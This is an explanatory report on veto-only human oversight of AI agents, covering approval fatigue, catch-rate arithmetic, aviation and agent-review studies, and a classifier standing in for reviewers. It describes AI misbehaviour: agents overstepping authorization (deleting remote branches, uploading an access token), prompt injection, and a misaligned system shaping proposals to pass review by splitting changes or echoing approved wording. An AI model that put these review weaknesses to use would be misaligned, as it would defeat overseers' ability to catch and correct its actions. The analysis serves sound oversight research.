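# Veto-only human oversight of AI: which kinds of misbehavior it catches and which it misses

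## What veto-only oversight is and how to measure what it catches

Veto-only oversight means that an AI system's proposals go ahead unless a human rejects them, and that rejection is the exception. A proposal is any action, plan, answer or code change that the system shows a person before or while it takes effect. Programmers oversee coding agents this way when they watch a stream of commands and stop the occasional bad one. Pilots oversee autopilots this way too, as do drivers whose cars steer themselves on the motorway.

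The appeal of veto-only oversight is largely economic. When a machine is faster than a person and usually right, someone who only has to stop the bad cases can supervise far more work than they could do themselves. Regulators also rely on the power to veto. The European Union's AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to override or reverse the output and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar control. But a veto prevents only the harm that somebody recognizes in time, which depends on what the reviewer sees, how closely they look, how much the proposal itself sways their judgment, and how long they have to act.

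### Consent, exception and the levels of automation

Engineers began to classify such arrangements decades before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, and the ten-level scale of automation in general use today goes back to their report. At level 1 the computer offers no help; at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. In the wording of the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), three levels in the middle describe the human's power to stop an action:

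- Level 5: the computer suggests one course of action and "executes that suggestion if the human approves".
- Level 6: the computer "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution".
- Level 7: the computer "executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human".

The levels differ in what happens when the human does nothing. At level 5 the action waits. At level 6 it goes ahead when the time to veto runs out. At level 7 it has already happened, so a veto works only to the extent that the action can be undone. A user can restore a deleted file from a backup but cannot take back a password sent outside the company.

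The National Research Council cautioned that the levels are qualitative. It kept a separate scale for how a system gathers and displays information, which matters for oversight because a system can wait for approval of every action and still have sole control over what the approver sees. The council also advised lower levels for tasks with more uncertainty and risk.

One product can occupy several levels at once. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent that by default needs the user's approval to run commands or modify files, which is level 5. In the optional auto mode, the agent reads files and edits those inside the project without asking, while a second AI model judges the riskier actions in the human's place. The human becomes involved again only after that model has refused three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

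Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, reduce the scale to two strategies. Under management by consent, the machine acts only after the human explicitly approves (level 5). Under management by exception, the machine acts on its own unless the human intervenes (levels 6 and 7). In a survey, 206 airline pilots strongly favored management by consent over both management by exception and full automation, and most often gave control as the reason. Their preference shifted toward management by exception when time was short, the workload was high or the task mattered little. People also have the least attention to spare for a machine's mistakes under these conditions, though mistakes on unimportant tasks do less harm.

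The preference for consent assumes that a pilot who must approve an action will notice when it is wrong. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, found that airline pilots in a simulator often did not notice. Requiring consent reliably protects against an absent reviewer, because no action goes ahead without approval. But if a reviewer clicks "approve" without reading, a bad action goes ahead as it would under management by exception, only a little later and with a record of human approval.

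Explicit approval can become a default when users face many requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and warns of approval fatigue, in which users scrutinize requests less as the requests pile up. Approving takes a keystroke, whereas rejecting takes a reason, an interruption and often a new instruction to the agent. Many products also offer an "always allow" button, which lets the agent take that kind of action without asking again, so the user can only object. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle such permissions, cautions that repeated approval "may reflect fatigue rather than preference". A system that treats a long run of approvals as evidence of what the user wants may therefore be learning from clicks that expressed no judgment.

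Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed the public documentation of 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. They found that 15 use runtime approval, in which the user approves or rejects individual operations while the agent works. Sixteen let users set boundaries such as permitted directories, and 14 let them write rules in advance, so most systems combine several controls. A single request such as "refactor the authentication module" can produce dozens of approval prompts, and Wang and colleagues describe the users who face them as "OK-button machines". They still argue for keeping the human involved, because only the user knows what the user meant. They found no production system that relied on a model to check each action against the user's original request, though Anthropic's auto mode comes close.

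### Who proposes, who can reject, and what silence does

Much of the evidence on vetoes comes from fields older than AI agents, and it applies to AI oversight only to the extent that the arrangements are similar. We can compare these arrangements by asking who makes the proposal, who can reject it, and what happens if that person doesn't respond.

| Setting | Who proposes | Who can reject | What silence does | Nearest level |
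|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent with runtime approval | The agent | The user | The agent waits | 5 |
| AI agent with standing permission | The agent | The user, by interrupting or undoing | The action goes ahead | 7 or higher |
| Clinical decision support | Diagnostic or treatment software | The clinician | The suggestion lapses, unless the software has already filled in the order | 4 |
| Supervised autopilot | The machine, by flying or steering | The pilot or driver | The machine carries on | 7 |
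| Code review | The author of the change, human or AI | The reviewer | The change waits | 5 |
| Drug-safety alert | The clinician | The clinician, after a warning from the software | The order waits or goes through, depending on the alert | Roles reversed |

Clinical decision support is software that suggests a diagnosis or a treatment, for example by marking a suspicious area on a scan. It usually ranks just below the veto levels, because the clinician still has to write the report or the order. It becomes veto-only when the software drafts the report and leaving the text alone means accepting it. In both forms the clinician, like the supervisor of an agent, must judge an answer that a machine has already given. Evidence from medicine can therefore show how a machine's answer affects judgment, but it is less informative about what happens when the reviewer does not respond.

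With a supervised autopilot, the proposal and the action are the same event. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes how the pilot's job changed from moving the controls to monitoring a system that moves them, as automation took over most of the flying between takeoff and landing. Pilots now make fewer wrong control inputs but more often fail to step in when they should.

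A veto also has to work when the overseer uses it. In April 1994 the copilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya accidentally engaged the mode that makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The crew noticed that something was wrong and pushed on the control column to continue the landing, but the autopilot trimmed the nose up. As Olson recounts, the autopilot's design at the time did not let pilots override it this way, and the crew never worked out what it was doing. The aircraft stalled and 264 people died. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of AI agents across software, robotics and laboratories, warns against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

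When a user denies a command, a software agent may pursue the same goal another way. For this reason, *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that tools distinguish between denying a single action and ruling out an entire approach. The distinction matters when the agent keeps trying, because a reviewer who rejects half of all bad attempts, judging each one independently, will let at least one of three through seven times out of eight.

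Code review is management by consent in most organizations. An author submits a change, and it enters the shared code only after a colleague reads and approves it. Some open-source projects instead use "lazy consensus", under which a change goes in unless someone objects within a stated time, which is almost exactly the definition of level 6. Code review is a favorable case for human oversight because the reviewer usually has more time than a pilot and can see the whole change. Defects that code reviewers miss would probably also be missed by a user who reads a permission prompt in two seconds.

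Drug-safety alerts reverse the roles. The clinician proposes a prescription, and the software checks it against the patient's allergies, other drugs and dose limits and warns of any conflict. Clinicians override most of these warnings. The evidence is still useful because it concerns people who face a long series of prompts that are mostly not worth acting on. But the figures can't be applied directly to veto-only oversight, because there the human has to find the objection, while a clinician who overrides an alert has already had it raised and explained by the software.

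### Seven kinds of misbehavior

Whether a veto catches a bad proposal depends heavily on what is wrong with it. Seven kinds of flaw cover most cases, and each poses a different problem for the reviewer.

1. Openly harmful actions. A command sends a file of passwords to an unknown address. Anyone who reads the command and understands it can see the harm.
2. Actions beyond what the user authorized. Asked to "clean up old branches", an agent deletes copies of the code on the shared server as well as on the user's machine. The action fits the request, and only the user knows that it goes too far.
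3. Plausible wrong answers. A diagnosis fits most of the findings but is mistaken, or a patch passes its tests and computes the wrong total at the end of the month. Spotting the error takes about as much knowledge as producing the right answer.
4. Harm in how a sound plan is carried out. A pilot enters a new landing runway, which is correct, and the flight computer also deletes the altitude restrictions that the pilot had entered earlier. Someone who approves the plan has not seen the step that causes the trouble.
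5. Omissions. Software that reads scans leaves a tumor unmarked, or an agent's report leaves out a failed test. The reviewer has nothing in front of them to reject.
6. Harm that shows only over many cases. A system for ranking job applicants places one group slightly lower, and every single ranking is defensible.
7. Proposals shaped to pass review. A system splits a suspicious change into harmless-looking pieces, or describes it in the words that reviewers tend to approve.

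This list sorts misbehavior by what the reviewer faces, whereas Anthropic sorts it by cause and gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager, meaning that it understands the goal and tries to help but takes a step the user would not approve, such as using a credential it happened to find. It may make an honest mistake, such as treating a shared resource as a private test copy. Someone may have planted instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads, an attack known as prompt injection. Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and one that tried to change the structure of a live database. The company attributes all three to overeagerness.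 It wrote that it did not currently see misaligned goals in practice, though it tests every model for them.

Causes and kinds of misbehavior do not correspond one to one. Overeagerness mostly produces actions beyond what the user authorized. An honest mistake can produce a wrong answer, an omission or a badly executed plan. Planted instructions often call for something openly harmful, such as stealing data, though a careful attacker will disguise it. A misaligned model could produce any of the seven kinds and is the most likely source of proposals deliberately shaped to pass review, though a model with no goal of its own can also learn to shape proposals this way if training rewards approval.

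Anthropic argues that the defense in all four cases is to block the action. This simplifies the reviewer's job, because they don't have to work out why an agent is trying to delete a database before stopping it. But it works only when there is an action to block and the action looks wrong. A reviewer can't block an omission, and has no reason to block any one of ten thousand rankings that each look fine but together cause harm.

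### The arithmetic of a veto

Four quantities determine what a veto achieves. The base rate, p, is the share of proposals that are bad. The visible share, v, is the share of bad proposals that the reviewer could recognize as bad from what is shown, with the knowledge and time available. The rejection rate, h, is the share of those recognizable proposals that the reviewer rejects. The false-veto rate, f, is the share of good proposals that the reviewer rejects.

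The catch rate, meaning the share of bad proposals that the human rejects, is then

catch rate = v × h

and the residual error rate, meaning the share of bad proposals among those that go ahead, is

residual error rate = p(1 − vh) / [p(1 − vh) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

The numerator counts the bad proposals that get through, and the denominator counts all proposals that get through. The formula assumes that a reviewer never rejects an error they cannot see. A reviewer who rejects such errors at the same rate as good proposals will catch a few by luck, but the difference is tiny at realistic values of f.

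Suppose 100 of 10,000 proposals are bad, 60% of the bad ones have visible errors, and the reviewer rejects half of those, along with 2% of the good proposals. The reviewer then catches 30 bad proposals, misses 70, and wrongly rejects 198 of the 9,900 good ones. Of the 9,772 proposals that go ahead, 70 are bad, so human review cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.72%, with more than six false vetoes for every correct one.

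Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change to the example | Bad proposals caught, of 100 | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0.72% |
| Reviewer rejects every visible error (h = 1) | 60 | 0.41% |
| Every error is visible (v = 1) | 50 | 0.51% |
| No false vetoes (f = 0) | 30 | 0.70% |
| Ten times as many false vetoes (f = 20%) | 30 | 0.88% |

A reviewer who pays perfect attention still lets 40 bad proposals through, because the catch rate can't exceed the visible share. More training, staffing or exhortation can't raise that limit unless it changes what the reviewer sees or knows. If the reviewer becomes more suspicious and rejects more good proposals without catching more bad ones, bad proposals make up a slightly larger share of those approved.

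The numbers in the example are assumed, which is a legitimate way to use such a formula. The National Research Council describes a 1981 nuclear safety study whose analysts did not know the true rates of human error. They assumed some rates, scaled them up and down, and looked for the circumstances in which human error made a big difference. The council trusted this use of reliability analysis more than the single "hard numbers" such analyses also produce.

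A single catch rate also averages over very different kinds of error. Suppose half of a system's bad proposals are openly harmful. The reviewer can see the harm in 95% of these and rejects 80% of the ones where it is visible, catching 76% of this half. The other half do harm that shows only over many cases, so the reviewer catches none of them, and the overall catch rate is 38%. If the developer then fixes the openly harmful half, the catch rate falls to zero, although the system has become safer and the reviewer has not changed.

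Approval rates are the easiest figure for companies to collect, but they are a poor measure of what reviewers catch. In the worked example, 97.7% of proposals go ahead. With the same rate of false vetoes, a reviewer who caught no errors would approve 98.0% and one who caught every error would approve 97.0%, a difference of only one percentage point. The 93% acceptance rate in Claude Code therefore doesn't prove that users are careless. If only 1% of the prompts concerned something harmful, at least six in seven rejections were of harmless proposals, and many of those users may have wanted the job done differently.

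Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which proposals were bad, including the ones that nobody noticed. This is hard, as Anthropic's test of the model that stands in for the human in auto mode shows. The model let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions, which would be a catch rate of 83%, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for actions of this type could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. More important, the 52 came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so a person had noticed every one. The test therefore provides a good deal of information about h but almost none about v. If people notice 60% of overeager actions, and the model misses all the rest, its real catch rate is about 50%.

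Researchers can measure what veto-only oversight catches and misses by planting known errors among ordinary proposals, or by auditing a random sample of approved proposals in much greater depth than the original reviewer could. Planted errors include only the kinds that the people planting them think of, and an audit still misses errors the auditors can't detect.

### When a sensible reviewer says no

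Part of h reflects a reasonable choice by the reviewer rather than diligence. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s to describe how radar operators and listeners pick out faint signals, treats every such judgment as a decision under uncertainty. The reviewer might see an odd file name, a dose at the top of the range, or a command that affects more than it should. Good proposals sometimes have these features too, so the reviewer needs a rule for how much evidence is enough for a veto.

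The rule follows from comparing expected costs. Approving a proposal costs something if it is bad, so the expected cost is the probability that it is bad, given the evidence, times the cost of a miss. Rejecting costs something if the proposal is good, so the expected cost is the probability that it is good times the cost of a false veto. The reviewer should reject when approving has the higher expected cost. Bayes' rule splits the odds that a proposal is bad into two factors, the odds before looking, p/(1 − p), and the strength of the evidence. Rearranging gives the threshold: reject when the evidence is more likely under "bad" than under "good" by a factor greater than

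[(1 − p)/p] × [cost of a false veto / cost of a miss].

If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false veto, the factor is 9.9 at a base rate of 1% and about 100 at a base rate of 0.1%. At either base rate, the reviewer rejects once the probability that the proposal is bad passes one in eleven. But when errors are rarer, the reviewer needs ten times stronger evidence to reach that probability, so a sensible reviewer rejects less often.

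The effect on the catch rate can be severe. Suppose every error is visible in principle, and the reviewer's impression of a proposal varies along a bell curve, with bad proposals scoring on average two standard deviations higher than good ones. That is fairly good discrimination. With misses still ten times as costly, the best possible policy gives these results:

| Base rate | Evidence factor needed | Bad proposals rejected | Good proposals rejected |
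|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85% | 17% |
| 1% | 9.9 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 10% | 0.05% |

The reviewer's ability to tell errors from correct work is the same in every row, yet making the AI system a hundred times more reliable cuts the share of its errors that a rational reviewer stops from 85% to 10%. The system is still much safer overall because it makes so few errors. But anyone who expects the reviewer to stop a fixed share of errors will expect far too much when the system is reliable.

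The same losses from false vetoes and misses also limit how long a review should take. If each false veto among the 10,000 proposals wastes ten minutes and each miss wastes a hundred, the 30 catches save 3,000 minutes and the 198 false vetoes waste 1,980. The net gain is 1,020 minutes, or about six seconds per proposal. A reviewer who spends longer than that on each one loses more time than the reviews save, by the organization's own estimates.

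The evidence a reviewer should require before a veto then depends on how harmful a miss is relative to a false veto, and the reviewer may not use the right ratio. If a miss is a thousand times as harmful, the evidence required at a base rate of 0.1% drops to about 1 to 1, and the reviewer should reject on the slightest net evidence. But the reviewer bears the delay and irritation of a false veto, while a deleted shared branch or a leaked file largely harms other people. A developer who weighs the two errors equally will demand evidence of 99 to 1 at a base rate of 1%, ten times what the organization would want if it considers a miss ten times as harmful as a false veto. Some apparent inattention may therefore be a reasonable response to the wrong incentives.

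*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) suggests that reviewers approve more unauthorized actions than they should. In the experiment, people oversaw an agent that attempted 18 actions, seven of which (39%) went beyond what the user had authorized. If approving a bad action is ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, a reviewer facing that base rate should reject even when the evidence favors "good" by as much as six to one. Participants approved between 40% and 67% of the prompts for unauthorized actions, depending on the condition.

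The highest figure came from people who had first written their own permission rules. Their rules blocked 31 overreaching actions automatically, let 15 through and sent 199 to the participants, who approved 133. Those explicit approvals accounted for 90% of the overreaching actions that went ahead. Rules and participants together stopped 40% of the overreach, compared with 54% in a condition where participants were prompted about every such action. Rarity cannot explain the difference, since roughly half of the prompts that reached the rule-writers concerned overreach. Perhaps they assumed that their rules had already dealt with the dangerous cases, or perhaps they cared little about missing one in an experiment. In everyday use overreach is presumably far rarer than seven actions in 18, so by the threshold argument people would probably catch a smaller share of it than these participants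 did.

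## What the reviewer is shown before deciding

People who veto an action usually judge it from a description, such as a command in a permission prompt, a plan in a few bullet points, a list of waypoints on a cockpit screen, or an agent's own account of what it has done. Anything the description leaves out that the reviewer doesn't already know lowers the visible share v, and therefore the highest catch rate the reviewer can reach.

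### From an action to its description

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to update the library (a package of ready-made code) that handles payments in an online shop. The agent asks for permission to run a one-line command that installs the newest version. The command is accurate, but it doesn't show four things that might make the programmer refuse.

- Side effects. The installation also replaces eleven other packages that the new version depends on. The command names only the package that the agent wants, and the installer works out the rest when it runs.
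- Unstated assumptions. "Update" could mean the newest version or just the latest repairs to the version already in use. The agent took the newest version without treating this as a decision, so it had nothing to report.
- Sources not consulted. The library's makers published a page of warnings about the new version, which the agent never opened. A log of what an agent did has no entry for a page it didn't read.
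- Guessed parameters. The new version needs a time limit for each payment. The agent found no value in the project and entered 30 seconds. In the settings file, this guess looks exactly like a number that somebody chose.

A longer description would solve part of the problem. A list of the replaced packages would expose the side effects, and a note such as "not found, assumed 30 seconds" would expose the guess. The assumption and the unread page are harder to expose because the agent usually writes the description and can report a choice only if it recognizes that it made one. The programmer may still notice the problem if they already know about the warnings, but the prompt would not reveal it.

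### Errors in the goal and errors in carrying it out

Olson and Sarter ran a controlled test of how well pilots notice such things when a machine cannot act without their consent. They had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while responding to clearances, which are air traffic controllers' instructions to change route, altitude or speed. Each descent contained a different conflict for the pilot to detect. The researchers also varied the time pressure and whether the display presented information as text or graphics.

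*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) distinguishes goal conflicts from implementation conflicts. In a goal conflict, the air traffic control clearance itself is wrong. It may violate another restriction on the flight, or it may be impossible to follow, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is acceptable, but the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or does the task in an unexpected or undesirable way. A coding agent that proposes to delete a database the company still needs has made a goal error. If the agent correctly proposes to delete an old test database but its command also erases the backups, the error is in the implementation.

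The pilots missed conflicts more often under time pressure. They were particularly bad at noticing implementation conflicts, which they missed most often when the automation did more than they expected.

The way pilots monitor automation helps explain this result. Olson describes how pilots in highly automated cockpits have moved from scanning all the instruments to checking particular indications to confirm that the system is doing what they expect. After changing the landing runway, for example, a pilot checks that the new one appears but doesn't think to look for the altitude restrictions, which the system has deleted. The designers made it delete them because a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction, which makes the old descent profile useless. But when the change is only to a parallel runway, controllers expect the aircraft to keep to the restrictions.

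The same check works better when the automation does too little, because the reviewer can see that an expected change is missing. In a crew report in the magazine In Flight USA, a pilot loaded a revised departure route and saw that the page still displayed the old one, with a gap in it. The pilot entered the new route by hand but forgot to select one part of it, and both crew members missed this when they later verified the route. Newer equipment also still makes unwanted extra changes. A pilot's account published by OPSGROUP, an information-sharing group for flight crews, describes a system in which loading a new route also wipes the cruise altitude, takeoff speeds, departure runway and winds. The pilot would rather change the one affected waypoint by hand.

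An entry can also look correct and still contain an implementation error. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, was cleared to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo and entered "R" in the flight computer. The screen showed the letter they had typed, but in the computer's database "R" stood for a different beacon about 100 miles away in the opposite direction. The aircraft turned almost completely around while descending among mountains, and crashed.

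Reviewers may miss an error even when they have the relevant information in front of them. In one simulator study that Olson describes, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page with the relevant information still missed the error. Olson blames the page's cluttered layout of similar-looking numbers. A flight computer also holds far more data than its screen can display at once, so pilots must first suspect a problem and then remember which page would reveal it. Code reviewers, too, miss defects when they can see the whole change.

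Automation can also remove a chance to notice a bad goal. When software loaded clearances into the flight computer automatically, pilots were less likely to spot an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above them. They knew less about the aircraft's current state, and when the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some looked for a fault in the autopilot. Olson notes that other research suggests automation can instead free pilots from details and improve their grasp of the whole route.

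Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, the dissertation behind this research, links poor detection to high trust in air traffic control and, more surprisingly, to low trust in automation. Perhaps pilots who distrust automation use it less and so predict its behavior less well. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on their aircraft type were the least likely to notice the automation's inappropriate behavior, possibly because they had forgotten parts of their training and did not yet have enough experience to make up for it. Users of AI agents may have a similar problem for longer, since a new model can behave differently from the one they had learned to predict.

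The experiment probably overstates how vigilant pilots are on ordinary flights, where conflicts are much rarer than one per descent. The computers were also older and simpler than today's AI agents, but the distinction between goals and implementation still applies well to agents. An agent's plan consists mostly of goals, which may help explain why users reject plans more often than single commands.

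### What an agent's record leaves out

Agents that use a web browser are also hard to review because the reviewer often has to judge an answer from a record of how the agent found it. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three small studies of such reviews at Microsoft Research. They used Magentic-UI, a system whose agent can browse websites, run code and work with files. Users see a trace that records the plan, each action and the reason for it, with summaries and screenshots. They can edit the plan, take over the browser, and approve or reject irreversible actions.

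In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology firm each ran three tasks at the same time. They knew about AI agents but had never used this system. Leaving aside runs that hit technical problems or ran out of time, the person and the agent together failed at these rates:

- Adding a Hawaiian pizza to an online shopping cart: one failure in nine attempts.
- Listing every tuna appetizer on a recipe website: five failures in ten.
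- Working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes: ten failures in twelve.

These errors survived human oversight and show how each kind of information disappears. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent never scrolled down to the site's appetizer section, although the section's heading was visible. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed but still didn't reach the correct answer.

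The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two participants noticed. The system had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues counted such default choices as correct unless the participant had specified something else, so a stricter standard would have produced more failures.

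In the failed pizza order, the log was wrong rather than incomplete. The participant had also ordered side dishes, and the log listed three items added to the cart when the cart held only two. The participant read the log and believed it, and reading it more carefully would not have helped.

Reviewers don't always veto a problem they notice. One participant saw that the agent was using an unofficial website but trusted it anyway. Another accepted five of the six relevant recipes as "probably good enough", which may have been a sensible use of their time. Sometimes the correct answer depended on the user. Three participants noticed that aquarium prices changed from day to day, and they wanted different calculations: the average, highest or weekend price. Showing the agent's assumptions is valuable in such cases even if the agent hasn't made an error, because only the user can choose among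 the alternatives.

The trace held much of the missing information, but nine of the 12 participants found it frustratingly long or repetitive. Many wanted to do something else while the agent ran, and would then have to read through a long trace to learn what had happened.

### Shorter records and reasonable-looking processes

For the second study, the researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand. Twelve people took part, including eight from the first study. With each kind of summary, they judged two wrong answers and one correct answer, and they could always consult the full trace. They could also say they had too little information to decide, which the researchers counted as correct for some tasks.

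| Summary design | What it shows | Right verdicts on wrong answers | Right verdicts on correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | The answer and a short justification, with links to screenshots | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of the task's requirements, and the agent's assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8.7 minutes |

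Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same. But an agent can visit the right website, open the right page and still read the wrong price. A flowchart of that work would show only sensible steps, so the reviewer would see a good plan and miss the error in carrying it out.

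The specification design directed attention to the result by listing what had to be true for the answer to be correct, and it could show that the agent had failed to find something. One participant said that the other two designs conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any". But the specification took longest, and some participants found it hard to follow without an account of what the agent had done. Participants using it went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citation design, so some of its advantage may come from the extra reading. Each design also had its own tasks, so the errors in the specification group may have been easier to find.

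On average, participants liked the full trace least, but those who also ranked the designs by how well they supported checking put it first. They apparently knew the full trace contained the evidence but didn't want to read through it.

### Faster reviews with the same catch rate

The final interface combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement carried a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. A list of assumptions appeared with the requirements. Clicking on an item took the reviewer to the relevant text and screenshot, with the important part highlighted.

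Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the ordinary trace for four answers and the new interface for the other four, with about five minutes per answer and free use of the web. Accuracy rose from 73% (35 of 48 verdicts) with the ordinary trace to 77% (37 of 48) with the new interface. The detailed figures imply that participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface, so the improvement came from rejecting two fewer good answers.

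The new interface seemed to save time. Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with it, compared with 271 seconds with the ordinary trace. But when they missed an error, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. Misplaced confidence matters because it gives a reviewer no reason to look again or ask somebody else.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the check marks may have contributed. The researchers prepared the annotations by hand but deliberately based them on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green check mark. Participants also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether the text matched a screenshot, and missed errors elsewhere. Many participants used their free access to the web to do the task themselves,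 which may have hidden some of the interface's benefit. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

Samples of 12 are useful for discovering what can go wrong, but poor for measuring how often it does. A difficulty that affects one user in five has a 93% chance of appearing at least once among 12 randomly chosen users. But even if we treat all 24 verdicts on wrong answers as independent, a catch rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 72%. The participants also all worked for a large technology firm and faced far more wrong answers than most users would expect.

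The evidence comparing designs is even weaker. The results are compatible with the final interface moderately reducing accuracy or greatly improving it, so they don't show that it made no difference. The time saving could also be due to chance. The researchers calculated 95% confidence intervals for nine comparisons, and only the interval for the rise in confidence about missed errors excluded zero, barely. If the nine comparisons were independent and the interface had no effect, chance would produce at least one such result more than a third of the time. The rise in confidence is therefore a plausible warning that needs a larger test. The participants' explanations are better evidence of how the errors got through, because several people independently described trusting a result for the same reason.

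### Why neither more detail nor less is enough

Full traces take too long to read, while summaries encourage reviewers to judge the process and infer that the result is correct. This inference is reasonable because a good process leads to correct results more often than a bad one, but it fails when an agent makes a small mistake within a sensible plan. As agents get better at planning, such mistakes are likely to make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

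Reading takes considerable time. In the final study, participants spent almost four minutes on each answer and still accepted 11 of the 24 wrong ones with each interface. If only 1% of an agent's answers were wrong and the catch rate stayed at 54%, people would spend 11 to 12 hours reviewing for every wrong answer they caught. That might be worthwhile for large bank transfers, but hardly for restaurant recommendations.

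Links from a summary to the trace shorten the search for evidence, but they lead only to evidence the agent collected. Participants worried about better sources the agent had never opened, and one complained that citations "force us to go on the same path". Even someone who reads the entire trace sees only what the system records. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also caution that an AI's explanations may not match the process that produced its answer.

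Reviewers can sometimes check the result instead of relying on the description. The participant who believed the pizza log could have opened the cart and counted the items in a few seconds. To check the savings in the aquarium question, however, a reviewer had to find the ticket prices, decide which ones applied to the family, and redo the calculation, which was most of the work they had given the agent.

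## How attention falls when most proposals are fine

A permission prompt can show everything a user needs to know and still fail to stop a bad command, because the user may approve it without reading it. The rejection rate h is then low even for errors in plain view. People who review a long run of good proposals look less closely for at least three reasons:

- Rational relaxation. Rare errors raise the threshold for a sensible veto and justify less scrutiny. New information about the base rate or the cost of a miss can change this at once.
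- Habituation. People respond less and less to something that keeps recurring without consequence. A user who has pressed the same key at a hundred similar prompts starts to press it before taking in what the prompt says. The number of prompts matters here, and so does how alike they look.
- Declining vigilance. Attention to a monotonous task lapses as time passes, and a break helps to restore it.

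Approval fatigue can involve all three. It isn't always a mistake, since reading every command properly can take more time than the rare catches save.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a direct test of how closely people read permission prompts. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a purpose-built environment on what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior the researchers were measuring.

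The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier, the model that stands in for the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. In 800 cases only the classifier blocked the command, and in six cases only the tester did. The other figures in this table follow from those totals:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
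| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' vetoes to the classifier's would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers blocked 15% of the commands the classifier blocked, but only six (5%) of the 116 it allowed. If people and the classifier had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116. Some of what makes a command hard for the classifier to recognize apparently also makes it hard for people.

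Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline, which most people call approval fatigue, accounts for only about 36 of the 910 misses. If testers had kept blocking 17% throughout, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143. Even early on, five out of six testers missed the danger. They may have been used to approving prompts in their ordinary work, failed to understand the command, or not cared what happened to a codebase that wasn't theirs.

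The decline could have any of the three causes, since more prompts mean more repetition, more time on the task, and more evidence that the agent is safe. Someone who starts with no idea how often bad commands occur should, by a standard rule of thumb, put the chance that the next command is bad at 14% after five harmless prompts and at 2% after fifty. But a clearly dangerous command should outweigh that change in expectations if the tester reads it, so it is more likely that many testers had stopped reading.

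Another possible explanation is that testers who approve everything quickly get through more prompts, which would make careless people overrepresented late in the sessions. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. A better test of the causes would randomize the position, give some testers a break, change how the prompt looks for others, and tell a third group how often dangerous commands occur.

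### How far to trust the tester study

With more than a thousand testers, chance isn't a serious concern and matters less than the test conditions. The true catch rate under these conditions is probably between 12% and 16%.

The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and developers may be more careful with a live database than with a practice project. But the testers knew they were being assessed, which usually makes people more careful. The planted command also replaced the text of a routine prompt, so it probably had little to do with their work and should have stood out. It is hard to say whether developers would catch such a command more or less often than the testers did.

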